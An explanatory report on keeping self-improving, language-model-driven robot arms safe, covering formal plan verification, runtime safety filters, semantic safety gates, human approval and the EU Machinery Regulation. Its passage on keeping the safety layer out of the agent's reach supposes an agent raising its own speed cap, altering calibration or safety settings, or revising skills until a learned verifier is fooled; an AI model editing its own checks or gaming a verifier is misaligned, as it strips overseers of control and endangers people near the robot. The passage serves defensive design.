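where x is the set of joint positions and u is the commanded change. A command shifts every position in a cell by the same amount, so positions that start in one cell always end up in one cell together. Checking a single representative position therefore covers the whole cell.

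For each task, the system labels every cell in which the arm would touch an obstacle as unsafe, and the cells that reach the target as the goal. It then looks for a path that satisfies

(G not unsafe) and (F goal)

Building the grid took 50 minutes, but it only has to be built once. Adapting it to a new task and finding a path took about a tenth of a second. In a single attempt at each task, the robot picked up an object from a cluttered table, pressed a lift button and harvested a berry among branches without hitting anything.

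The proof applies to the arm's path. It assumes that the cameras locate the obstacles correctly and that the arm stays within 1 cm of its commanded position. Long and colleagues measured the arm's position error on the robot and enlarged every obstacle by 1 cm to allow for it. The manufacturer's software closes the fingers, and the proof doesn't show that the object will stay in the grip.

The simple model stops working once the arm touches something. Suppose two positions lie in the same cell, but the elbow rests against a shelf in the first and is just clear of it in the second. The same command now moves the arm in the second position but not in the first, so checking one position no longer covers both.

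Whether a grip holds also depends on friction, which the robot can't see. If two fingers each press on a bottle with force N, they can hold a weight of up to 2μN, where μ measures how well the surfaces grip each other. A 1 kg bottle weighs about 9.8 newtons. With N = 12 newtons and μ = 0.5, the fingers can hold 12 newtons, which is enough. If water lowers μ to 0.3, they can hold only 7.2 newtons, and the bottle slips. A model whose only proposition is "bottle in gripper" represents both cases as the same state.

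Soft objects also have far more possible states than rigid ones. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid bottle. If the model divides each into ten ranges, there are a million combinations. Describing a towel roughly, by the positions of 100 points, takes 300 numbers, which gives 10³⁰⁰ combinations. Engineers can replace these with a few propositions such as "corner on corner", but then the proof doesn't cover any crease that the propositions leave out.

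### Proofs for generated manipulation plans

*SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applied formal checks to plans that a small language model wrote for a real arm stacking blocks. The plans use a formal language in which every action has preconditions and effects. For example, the arm can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. A verifier checks whether each action is possible, whether the plan obeys the safety rules and whether it reaches the goal. The arm carries out only plans that pass. If a plan fails, the language model receives the reason and tries again.

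In 30 trials, the verifier accepted 19 plans and rejected 11. The arm completed 14 of the 19. In the other five, it placed a block inaccurately or the stack grew beyond its reach. Those plans were valid in the formal model, which did not include placement errors or a limit on reach.

A separate test used such a verifier to check plans for 200 written planning problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, with no special training, produced valid plans for 26.5% of them. The verifier found an impossible action in 73% of the plans and a broken safety rule in only 0.5%. The 0.5% figure may be too low, because the verifier stops at the first error and doesn't check impossible plans for safety violations.

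Xu and colleagues also used the verifier to train small models, which then produced valid plans for 70.5–76.0% of the problems. How often the plans broke safety rules depended heavily on the training examples. When a model trained on successful plans for tasks with no safety rules was given tasks with rules, 80% of its plans that reached the goal broke at least one. For a model trained on tasks where the safety rule blocked the obvious plan, 0.8% did.

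On the real arm, a vision-language model translated the photographs and the written safety rules into the formal problem. If it recorded the red block as blue, the verifier would prove something about the wrong scene. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents for the physical world, describes a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but whether those models had the right meaning remained unresolved. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes a partial remedy, a 2025 system that formally checks generated programs and explores the scene to confirm the relevant conditions before the program runs.

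Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *INPROVF*, go a step further than checking plans, because their language model writes new skills for a mobile robot with an arm. The robot's specification has the form

assumptions about the environment → guarantees about the robot

If an assumption turns out to be false, the guarantees no longer follow. In one example, a robot carries a cup between two tables and must never take an empty cup through a certain area. The specification assumes that a cup can become empty only while it is on a table. The cup then empties while the robot is carrying it, and the existing program would take it through the forbidden area.

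The language model proposes a new skill, driving back so that the robot can put the cup down and wait for a refill. Formal software then checks whether the robot can satisfy its specification with this skill, given what has happened. If it can't, the language model receives an explanation and tries again. The check treats the skill as a series of places and conditions, such as "cup in gripper". It doesn't cover whether the arm spills the drink on the way.

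Proofs can also help when skills pass their own tests but fail when run in sequence. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a method that checks generated robot programs one at a time and then proves, under stated assumptions, that combinations of them follow the same rules. As with written descriptions of skills, testers would no longer have to try every pair, but the proof would cover only the details included in the model.

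Formal checks are also limited to the problems their designers thought of, as Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. In their SafeGate system, a language model first lists the hazards in a command. SafeGate then applies fixed rules to accept the command, reject it or ask for more information. If a hazard matches none of the templates that people have written, SafeGate asks for a new one before continuing. Otherwise, it compiles the templates into conditions and checks the robot's plan against them.

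On Obi and colleagues' own benchmark, SafeGate accepted none of 100 unsafe commands and 77 of 83 safe ones. Two earlier systems that relied on formal constraints accepted 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands. But SafeGate's list of hazards comes from a language model, so the formal part of the check can't show that the list is complete. The researchers also tested the system on a real robot but describe those results only in general terms.

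### Errors that trials miss

Supporters of formal methods can accept these limits and still argue that partial proofs are worth having. Suppose a program fails only when a person appears during one step, which happens in one run out of 1,000. Fifty trials have about a 5% chance of including such a run. A model checker will always find the failure, as long as the model allows a person to appear at that step.

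In a real example from VASO, the first plan had the drone climb at 1 metre per second for 10 seconds, although it had to stay below 10 metres. Yang and colleagues explain that the drone would reach the limit and rise slightly further before the next command arrived. They think a person reading the plan could easily miss this kind of error. VASO corrected it in one round by halving the climb speed.

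A counterexample also identifies the rule that was broken and the step where it happened, which is more useful for a repair than a report that the task failed. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of safety in manipulation, describes using formal checks both to guide repairs in this way and to stop bad plans before they reach the robot. Both uses catch mistakes without the robot having to make them, and in Xu and colleagues' experiment, none of the 11 rejected plans reached the arm.

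This is a good argument for adding proofs to an admission test, but not for dropping the trials. For the wet-bottle skill, a model checker could show that the program never opens the gripper before the arm reports it is over the bin, and that it always commands a stop after the camera detects a hand. The testers could then use their limited robot time to find out whether the wet glass slips and how often the camera misses a hand.

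## What limits can hold whatever the robot learns?

Developers have to repeat trials and proofs for every new skill. They can instead check one small layer of software thoroughly, keep it fixed and send every motor command through it. If that layer never lets the gripper move faster than 25 cm per second, the limit holds for the wet-bottle skill and for any skill the agent writes later. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as restricting what a learned controller may do rather than verifying the controller itself.

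The layer can enforce only limits on things it can measure. A speed limit requires only the robot's own joint sensors, but keeping away from a person's hand requires a camera, and a rule against handing over the wrong pill requires a system that can read the label.

### Limits on speed, force and space

The simplest layer compares a few numbers with fixed bounds. *LabGuard* (2026), a system for laboratory robots, keeps the gripper inside a box by requiring

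p_min ≤ p ≤ p_max

in each of the three directions, where p is the gripper's position. It also limits every joint to 80% of its top speed.

A speed limit reduces the harm from a collision. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is ½mv², so an arm with 5 kg of moving mass carries 2.5 joules at 1 metre per second but only about 0.16 joules at a quarter of that speed. A force limit works after contact has begun, so it can help even when a camera has missed someone's hand. ENPIRE's gripper, for example, stalls on a badly placed part.

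In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), the agent's tools and the code it writes can control the robot only through a separate service. The service caps speed and gripper force, and moves any target outside the permitted box back inside it. Moving the target keeps the arm in bounds but sends it somewhere the skill didn't specify, so a program that opens the gripper without checking its position could drop a bottle in the wrong place. *ROSClaw* (2026), which connects language-model agents to robots, instead rejects a forbidden command and returns the reason, so the agent can plan again.

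Robot software often accepts movement commands through several channels, so a speed limit on one type of command may not restrict the others. ROSClaw therefore also blocks any function or setting that isn't on a permitted list, and logs the blocked attempts. Its emergency stop works whatever the agent does.

Developers can also build protection into the primitives that the agent calls. SafeHarness, the system in *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026), plans every route around obstacles and keeps the arm clear of them while handling an object. On SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to simulated LIBERO tasks, the agent's collision avoidance rate was 57.5 percentage points higher with these primitives than without them, and its task success rate was 31.2 points higher. Limiting a robot's movement therefore doesn't always make it less useful.

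### A trusted controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture pairs a capable but untrusted controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor decides which one controls the robot. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the architecture for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while a system was running, which is much like giving a robot a new skill overnight.

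For the bottle arm, the verified controller might brake and hold still. Before each step of the new skill, the monitor calculates whether the arm could still stop safely after that step. If it could, the skill keeps control; otherwise the verified controller takes over before the step, while there is still room to stop.

The monitor doesn't have to depend on how the skill works. *PIER* (2026) notes that the Black-Box version of Simplex requires no access to the controller's internals, so it could supervise a neural network as well as a program. PIER's own method checks for specified visual evidence before a robot moves to the next stage of a task. The paper stresses that these checks don't provide Simplex's guarantees, because PIER has no verified backup.

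The backup also limits the states in which the new skill can run. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that the untrusted controller can operate only in states from which the backup is certain to recover. They enlarge this region by switching between several backups. Their tests concern mobile robots that follow a path. A backup for an arm is harder to choose because stopping isn't always safe. An arm that brakes hard while carrying an open cup of coffee may spill it on someone, and an arm that has trapped a hand should let go instead of holding still.

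### The barrier condition

A control barrier function lets the policy keep control but changes its commands when necessary. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is at least 0 in every safe state and negative in unsafe ones. The filter then allows only actions for which

dh/dt + a h ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which the safety margin changes and a is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large but has to shrink more slowly as it runs out.

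Suppose an arm is moving towards a stationary hand and must stay at least 0.2 m away. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.2. If v is the closing speed, then dh/dt = −v. With a = 2 per second, the condition becomes

v ≤ 2 (d − 0.2)

When the arm is 0.6 m from the hand, it may approach at up to 0.8 metres per second. At 0.3 m the limit is 0.2 metres per second, and at 0.2 m it is zero. Even if the arm starts at 0.6 m and always moves as fast as the condition allows, it will be 0.25 m from the hand after one second and just under 0.21 m after two, and it will never reach 0.2 m.

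When a command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest command that meets it. If the arm is 0.3 m from the hand and the policy commands 0.5 m/s towards the hand and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the forward speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The arm can then move around the hand instead of stopping in front of it.

This guarantee assumes that the arm can slow down as quickly as the condition requires. An arm that slows by only 0.5 metres per second each second needs 0.64 m to stop from 0.8 metres per second, so it would hit a hand 0.6 m away. The hand may also move. If it approaches at 0.5 metres per second from 0.3 m away, the arm has to retreat at 0.3 metres per second or more. If a shelf behind the arm blocks its retreat, the arm may have no permitted action left.

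### Filters on real arms

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter on a Franka arm with two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. The robot had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always blocking the direct path. A depth camera located the obstacle, and the filter kept an ellipsoid around the gripper from touching an ellipsoid around the obstacle.

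The arm hit the obstacle in all 80 runs without the filter. With the filter, it avoided the obstacle in all 240 runs of the main comparison but often failed at the task. Each figure in the table is the number of runs, out of 20, that completed the task without a collision.

| Task and VLA | No filter | Filter | Filter and varied demonstrations | Filter and demonstrations of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
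| Sponge, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Before filtering, π0.5 had closed the drawer in 45% of runs, although it hit the obstacle on the way. The filter pushed the arm into positions that the VLA's training demonstrations didn't cover, where the VLA moved unreliably. Huang and colleagues corrected this by replacing repetitive demonstrations with varied ones, such as curved approaches or approaches from the left and right. The total number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the improvement came from variety.

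The filter was still necessary despite the varied demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the newly trained π0.5 policies avoided collisions in only 65–80% of sponge runs with familiar obstacles and 35–50% with unfamiliar ones. With the filter, they avoided all collisions in both cases.

The obstacles in that experiment stood still. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a safety filter on a small SO-101 arm while someone carried a bottle or box across its path. The arm touched the object in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without. The sample is small and the object didn't move the same way each time, but the difference in contacts is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

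This filter covers the forearm and wrist as well as the gripper, since a robot reaching for a dish can knock over a glass with its forearm. In simulations with moving objects, it reduced the share of episodes in which the object was disturbed (displaced by more than 1 mm) from 65.6% to 27.3%. When Agarwal counted only recorded contact with the robot, the filter reduced the rate from 53.9% to 13.2%.

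Those remaining contacts show how a working system can fall short of its mathematical guarantee. The filter leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded, and its hazard positions are estimates. It also has no verified backup, so if no command satisfies the barrier condition, the software carries out the policy's original command. The filter therefore gives no protection in some of the most difficult situations.

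### Working out which states are already lost

A robot's distance from a person's hand doesn't always show whether the robot is safe. Suppose an arm must stay at least 20 cm from the hand. It is 30 cm away, closing at 1 metre per second, and can slow by at most 2 metres per second each second. The arm hasn't crossed the limit yet, but it needs 25 cm to stop, so even if it brakes immediately it will end up 5 cm from the hand.

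Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds such states in advance. As *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) explains, it values a state by taking the lower of its present safety margin and its future margin under the best possible control:

V(x) = min{ h(x), maxᵤ V(x′) }

where x′ is the state that follows action u. In the example, h is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, but V is 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15. A filter based on V would have intervened earlier. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) describes a stricter version, which treats disturbances as an opponent that always does the worst thing possible.

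The calculation can become enormous. Six joints have six positions and six speeds, and dividing each into ten ranges gives 10¹² states. Wan and colleagues describe a way to avoid this by analysing a limited family of movements beforehand, each ending in a stop. While the robot works, it chooses only movements whose possible positions miss every obstacle. If none qualifies, it finishes the last approved movement and stops. The method deliberately overestimates where the arm might go, so it sometimes rejects movements that are safe.

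### Filters that use a learned world model

No simple formula predicts when an open bag of sweets will spill. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) therefore trains a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after each action. The network compresses camera images, and a classifier learns which compressed scenes are failures. The reachability calculation then uses the world model's predictions. On a Franka arm, the resulting filter helped prevent a bag from spilling and cluttered objects from toppling, including when a person controlled the arm remotely.

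Such a filter can intervene too strongly. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a fixed sequence of commands always lifted an open bag and spilled the sweets. A filter that switched abruptly to a fallback limited the lifting but allowed very little movement along the table. The paper's alternative uses a learned barrier function to adjust commands more gradually.

Learning makes the filter useful in more situations but weakens its guarantee. Wan and colleagues point out that the proof behind one learned barrier applies to the exact function, which the neural network only approximates. The network needs its own verification, which the experiments with that barrier did not include. A self-improving robot may also learn a skill that creates scenes unlike any in the world model's training data, so the filter's predictions can become less accurate even if its weights stay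 fixed.

### Errors in perception

If a camera measures a hand as 10 cm farther away than it is, the barrier in the earlier example stops the arm 10 cm from the hand instead of 20 cm. If the error is 20 cm, the arm can reach the hand. Engineers can add the largest expected error to the minimum distance, as Long and colleagues did when they enlarged obstacles by 1 cm, but this doesn't help if the camera fails to detect the hand.

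Agarwal measured how much perception errors contributed to collisions. In one set of simulations with a moving object, the arm disturbed the object in 30.3% of episodes when the filter kept using the object's starting position. Tracking the object by camera reduced this to 22.4%. Exact shape and motion data from the simulator reduced it only to 18.4%, so perfect perception would still have left many collisions.

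A filter can also protect the wrong object. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model that named the hazard gave a plausible but incorrect description, and the filter guarded another object. An average collision rate can easily hide such failures.

### Hazards of meaning

Limits on a robot's path and speed can't prevent it from handing someone a knife blade first, because the knife can follow the same path at the same speed whichever way it points. A minimum distance from the person's hand doesn't help either, because the robot has to come close to hand over anything. Handing over the wrong pill is even harder to prevent, because the pill may have the same size and weight as the right one, and only a label or a prescription shows the difference.

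*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested such hazards with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on real robots. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Neither action requires a collision. Harm rates for six models from 2026 ranged from 9.1% to 76.9%. These rates include potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

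Some hazards that depend on what an object is can be turned into limits on where the robot may move things. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists a system called CORE that marks unsafe regions in camera images and filters the robot's commands accordingly. A developer could use this approach to keep open cups out of the space above a power strip. Something still has to recognise the strip and understand why liquid is dangerous there, and spatial limits can't be used to detect that a robot has picked up the wrong pill.

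### Rules that a model reads

Another approach is to write the rules in ordinary language and have a model apply them. *AutoRT* (2024), a Google DeepMind system that proposed practice tasks for a fleet of robots, gave its language model a "robot constitution". Some of the rules drew on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and others ruled out tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The robots also had force limits and human supervisors with a stop switch, so their safety didn't depend on the constitution alone.

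*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark to test this idea. A model receives a scene and an instruction, with or without a constitution, and judges whether the instruction is desirable. The test compares its answers with human judgments. The researchers also examined a trade-off between general and detailed rules. "A robot may not injure a human being" covers giving someone the wrong pill, but the model has to work out that the pill is wrong, while a detailed rule about medicines doesn't cover knives.

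*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark built from US hospital injury reports and physical limits on robots. The results showed a gap between recognising danger and acting safely. In written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average, but the best models correctly judged whether an action would reduce or increase the risk only 74% of the time. GPT-5's risk recognition was 40 percentage points lower in videos than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower.

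The benchmark also gave models 164 images with limits such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and asked them to point to objects the robot could handle. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of answers broke the stated limit. The leading models made the most mistakes about the shape and type of the gripper. More reasoning time helped, as did training on examples with explanations.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the last moment at which an injury could be prevented, it was off by 0.75 seconds on average. An arm moving at 0.8 metres per second travels 60 cm in that time, the whole distance in the barrier example. A model with this error can help plan a safe action but can't replace a filter that checks every command.

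These results are from September 2025, and newer models do better by Google's account. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. In their tests, it stopped a humanoid robot when someone approached and let the robot resume only after the person had left. Parada (2026) announced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It tests, among other things, whether a model refuses unsafe requests to use a tool and asks for human help when uncertain.

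Google DeepMind doesn't present these abilities as sufficient protection. Its *Gemini Robotics ER 2* model card (2026) tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that stopping for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends using separate low-level controllers with the on-device VLA to prevent collisions and regulate force.

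LEASH applies written rules repeatedly while the robot works. One gate examines the task before planning starts, another examines each proposed action, and a third checks steps such as pouring or opening the gripper just before they happen. At each gate, a model looks at the current images and gives the proposal a safety score s. The robot may proceed only if

s > τ

where τ is the threshold for that gate. If the robot plans to carry milk over a power strip, the action gate can reject the route before the arm moves, and the planner then has to find another.

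Harm fell for all six planning models, and four caused no harm on the real-robot tasks. Zhu and colleagues report that the gates largely preserved task completion. But 13 real tasks cover few of the hazards in a home. The researchers also found that some models became overly cautious in real scenes with people present, but behaved normally in similar simulated scenes. A threshold chosen in simulation may therefore be too strict or too lenient in a real kitchen.

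The score comes from a learned verifier, so an agent that keeps revising a skill until it passes the gates may find an action that only looks safe. A fixed limit on force or speed still applies then.

### Keeping the layer out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its safety limits may remove them without intending harm. Suppose the bottle arm keeps failing because it moves too slowly to finish in time. Raising the speed cap would increase its success rate, and an improvement loop that measures only success would keep the change.

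The coding agent in *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* works in an isolated workspace and can't modify the service that enforces the limits. Thea, the harness in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), takes a similar approach with a mobile robot. Before the robot drives, fixed code takes a new sensor reading and shortens or blocks any movement the robot doesn't have enough space for. The model "can neither skip nor persuade" these checks. The system also stops trying after too many failures.

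The settings the filter relies on need the same protection as its code, because the agent could undermine the filter by changing either. Altering the camera calibration, for example, could shift a hand by 20 cm in the filter's coordinates without changing the barrier condition. Changing the minimum distance, the list of hazards or the written safety policy could have a similar effect. The motors must also reject commands that bypass the filter.

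The filter also needs to account for what the robot is holding. If it models only the empty gripper, a skill that picks up a 20 cm knife can bring the blade to a person's hand while the gripper stays 20 cm away. The new skill would make the filter's model of the robot wrong, even though the agent hadn't changed the filter.

### What a fixed layer stops the robot from learning

A limit that prevents harmful skills can also rule out useful ones. In the earlier friction example, two fingers that press with at most 12 newtons each can lift a dry 1 kg bottle by friction alone, but not a wet one, however much the robot practices. To lift the wet bottle, the robot would have to support it from below or wait for someone to raise the force limit. Agarwal notes that a keep-out region suits only objects that the robot should never touch, so tasks that require contact with a hazard need another kind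 of limit.

Tight limits can also lead a robot to avoid damage but leave its task unfinished. On SafeLIBERO, the share of episodes in which the robot neither disturbed the hazard nor finished the task rose from 1.5% without Agarwal's filter to 21.9% with a version that guarded several parts of the arm. Such failures are usually better than collisions, but they would matter more if the robot stopped halfway through moving a hot pan.

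Practising with the filter on can reduce this drawback. Wan and colleagues describe a simulated arm that learned beside a person. A safety filter allowed an action only if the arm could stop completely before the person could enter its range. Collisions no longer cut practice short, and the learned policy improved as a result. In another method, giving the policy information about which actions were allowed sped up its training.

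A self-improving robot could use its filtered attempts in the same way and gain experience of the unusual positions that caused trouble in Huang and colleagues' experiment. But the resulting skill might depend on those limits, so if people later raise the speed cap or move the workspace boundary, they would have to test the skill again, even if nobody has changed its code.

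## Who must approve a robot that keeps changing?

Even with tests, proofs and fixed limits, someone has to choose the limits, decide which test results are good enough, and answer for the robot if it hurts somebody. For the bottle arm, people could have to make one decision a year or hundreds a night, depending on where in the process the company involves them.

### Where a person can decide

| Decision | How often | What the person can see | What the person can miss |
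|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the task and limits | Once per job | The list of tasks, the workspace, the speed and force caps | Hazards that nobody has thought of yet |
| Approving the verifier | Once per kind of task, and again as practice changes the rollouts | Its verdicts on recordings with known outcomes | Flaws that appear only once a skill exploits them |
| Approving each skill | After every change | The new code or note, test results, some recordings | Behaviour in untested situations |
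| Approving release | Once per version of the library | All changes together, with their test results | Rare failures, untested sequences of skills |
| Stopping the robot | At any moment | The robot at work | Anything too fast or too small to notice |

Setting limits takes little time, and the decision covers every skill the robot learns later. Approving the verifier likewise covers thousands of verdicts at once, but a mistake in that approval affects them all.

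Approving each skill separately takes far more work. If each of 100 robots proposes three new skills a night, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each skill, one night's proposals take 50 hours to review, which is more than six people can do in an eight-hour day. In ten minutes, a reviewer can read a short code change and watch a few recordings, but can't find out how well the grip holds a wet bottle from another supplier. For a retrained VLA, the reviewer has to rely on the test results.

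Reviewers have less work if they read only the versions that have passed an admission test. ReSkill's agent went through dozens of versions on its hardest tasks, but a person would have needed to read only the one it finally adopted. Approving the whole library once a week reduces the work further and lets the reviewer see how the changes fit together, but a useful repair may wait six days.

Stopping the robot requires no review beforehand, but someone has to be watching. If that person takes one second to react, an arm moving at 25 cm per second travels another 25 cm.

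A company would therefore probably do best to have people approve the limits, the verifier and each release. It could reserve individual approval for skills that involve new tools, new kinds of object or contact with people.

### A surgical robot that learned from one demonstration

Surgeons remove dead or infected tissue from a wound by repeating the same few steps, and one missed fragment can lead to a dangerous infection. In *AGRO-SUVIDE*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent learn this task for the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot for laboratories. They want a robot to carry out repetitive parts of an operation while a surgeon supervises closely.

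The agent studied one recording of an expert removing three fragments. It divided the recording into skills such as lifting, cutting and wiping, and wrote conditions for when each may start and when it is complete. A lift, for example, is complete only when the gripper has risen at least 2.9 cm. The agent then wrote code for each skill, and the robot ran each program three times under human supervision. If a program succeeded fewer than two times out of three, the researchers replaced it with a policy trained on human demonstrations, as they did for cutting and wiping.

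Those three supervised runs were also meant to confirm that each program was safe. By the formula for test trials, three runs without harm are consistent with a harm rate as high as 63%. Three runs can reveal an obviously dangerous program, but they can't show that a skill is safe enough for surgery.

The robot worked on a simulated wound, not on a patient or tissue. The wound was a gel made from glue, borax and glycerin, and the fragments were pieces of foam 5–8 mm across. The robot removed 85% of 60 fragments and cleared all three fragments in 12 of 20 batches. When an operator could step in once per batch, for example to cut a remaining strand with scissors, it cleared 19 of 20. The same help raised the result for a program with hand-written steps only from 3 batches to 6.

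This makes a strong case for keeping a person involved, but the person has to notice problems that the robot misses. Most of the remaining failures were incomplete cuts, in which a thin, transparent strand still held the fragment. The robot's monitor didn't detect the strand and accepted the cut, so the robot carried the fragment away. A surgeon who waited for the robot to report a problem would miss the most common failure.

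Jin and colleagues also compared the monitor with a human observer, and the two judged the end of each step about 0.2 seconds apart on average. The observer watched the same camera images, so this result mainly concerns timing and doesn't show that either would spot a transparent strand.

The stop control was more useful for visible dangers. In one experiment, the researchers trained the cutting and wiping policies on recordings without fixed start and end conditions. After a successful cut, the arm holding the scissors sometimes stayed in place, and the next step would have driven the other arm into it. The supervisor saw this and stopped the robot.

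With five fragments at a time instead of three, the robot removed 80% of 100 fragments in total. If failures are independent, it would clear all five without help only about a third of the time, so the surgeon couldn't leave it to work alone.

### What EU law requires from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, is the main EU safety law for robot arms. It applies from 20 January 2027. Some sources, including the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), give the original date of 14 January. A correction published in July 2023 changed that date (IBF Solutions, *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*).

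The law covers machines that companies build for their own use as well as those they sell. EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* notes an exemption for machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. Some prototypes in this field may therefore fall outside the law, but a self-improving arm that a packing company builds for its own production line would be covered.

The regulation has specific rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy:

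- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Software that performs safety functions must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for one year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

Another requirement, which covers all machinery, is that the control system must prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether the machine or an operator makes them. This expressly includes changes during the machine's learning phase, so a bottle arm that raised its own speed cap to finish on time could violate the requirement.

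The limit on tasks is only as strict as the task definition. Opening a drawer is outside "pack closed bottles into bins", but almost nothing is outside "handle household objects". Tobias Mahler, a law professor at the University of Oslo, points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) that the user, rather than the manufacturer, often decides what the robot should do and where, and may change both frequently. He expects technical standards to specify how the limits should adapt.

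The regulation also limits how much a manufacturer can rely on an operator's vigilance. Designers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", and emergency stops must be a backup to other protection. A company therefore can't let an agent rewrite skills overnight and base its safety case on someone watching the robot. Where relevant, designers must also make self-evolving machines explain to operators what they are going to do and why.

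### Which learning parts need an outside assessment?

Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that six high-risk categories require an outside assessor. Two of these involve machine learning. One is safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform safety functions. The other is machinery with such systems built in, for which the outside assessor checks only those systems, not the whole robot.

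The assessor is a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. It can examine a representative design, check an individual machine, or approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system. The last option seems best suited to a part that keeps learning, because the other two focus on a particular version.

A part belongs in these categories only if it has self-evolving behaviour and performs a safety function, meaning it protects against a risk. A camera system that stops the arm when it gets near a hand, and retrains itself on each day's images, meets both conditions. The wet-bottle skill probably doesn't if a separate, fixed safety filter limits the arm's force and keeps it away from people. The manufacturer could then do its own assessment of the robot, even though the agent rewrites the grip every night.

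This division makes sense for many bottle-packing hazards, because the outside assessor concentrates on the part that protects people. It works less well if the robot hands out medicine, because the skill that reads the label may be the only protection against a wrong pill. In that case the skill arguably performs a safety function, but the regulation doesn't address this directly.

Even when no outside assessment is required, the manufacturer must consider hazards from foreseeable changes in the robot before selling it, and the control system must prevent the robot from dropping objects it is holding. A skill that drops glass on people is therefore still unlawful, but no one outside the company has to check for the fault beforehand.

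It is also unclear whether the assessor should consider a saved program or the agent that can replace it. The recitals of the European Union law, the introductory passages that explain its purpose, exclude software that can't learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions. ReSkill's adopted programs, which run without a coding agent, are close to that description. But if an agent can replace the program overnight, the combined system evolves, even though each program stays fixed while it runs.

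### Does a frozen network have self-evolving behaviour?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after they enter use, or any trained model, including one whose weights never change after training.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, supports the broad reading. It argues that a trained network's behaviour came from learning and can be unpredictable in new situations, whether or not the network is still learning. The recitals give this view some support, because their reasons for requiring outside assessment include opacity and dependence on data, which frozen networks share.

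The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of "evolving" better. The exclusion for software "incapable of learning or evolving" also supports it, because a frozen network can no longer learn. Intertek would reply that the network acquired its behaviour by learning. Intertek sells assessment services, so it has a commercial interest in the broad reading, although that doesn't make its argument wrong.

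The two readings differ on a network that detects hands and stops the arm but no longer learns once in use. The broad reading requires an outside body to assess it, while the narrow one may not. If the network retrains itself at work, both readings require an outside assessment. Neither requires one for an ordinary grasping skill, because that skill has no safety function.

The European Commission is preparing a guide that may help. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, experts approved four chapters in November 2026, including one on protecting software against corruption. The editors had not fully agreed on the material about AI-supported safety functions. The guide won't be legally binding, so a court could still disagree with it.

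### When does a new skill count as a new machine?

Some changes are large enough that whoever makes them takes on the duties of a manufacturer and has to assess the machine again. The regulation calls such a change a substantial modification. It can be purely digital, but it has to meet all of these conditions:

- It happens after the machine goes on the market or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
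- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
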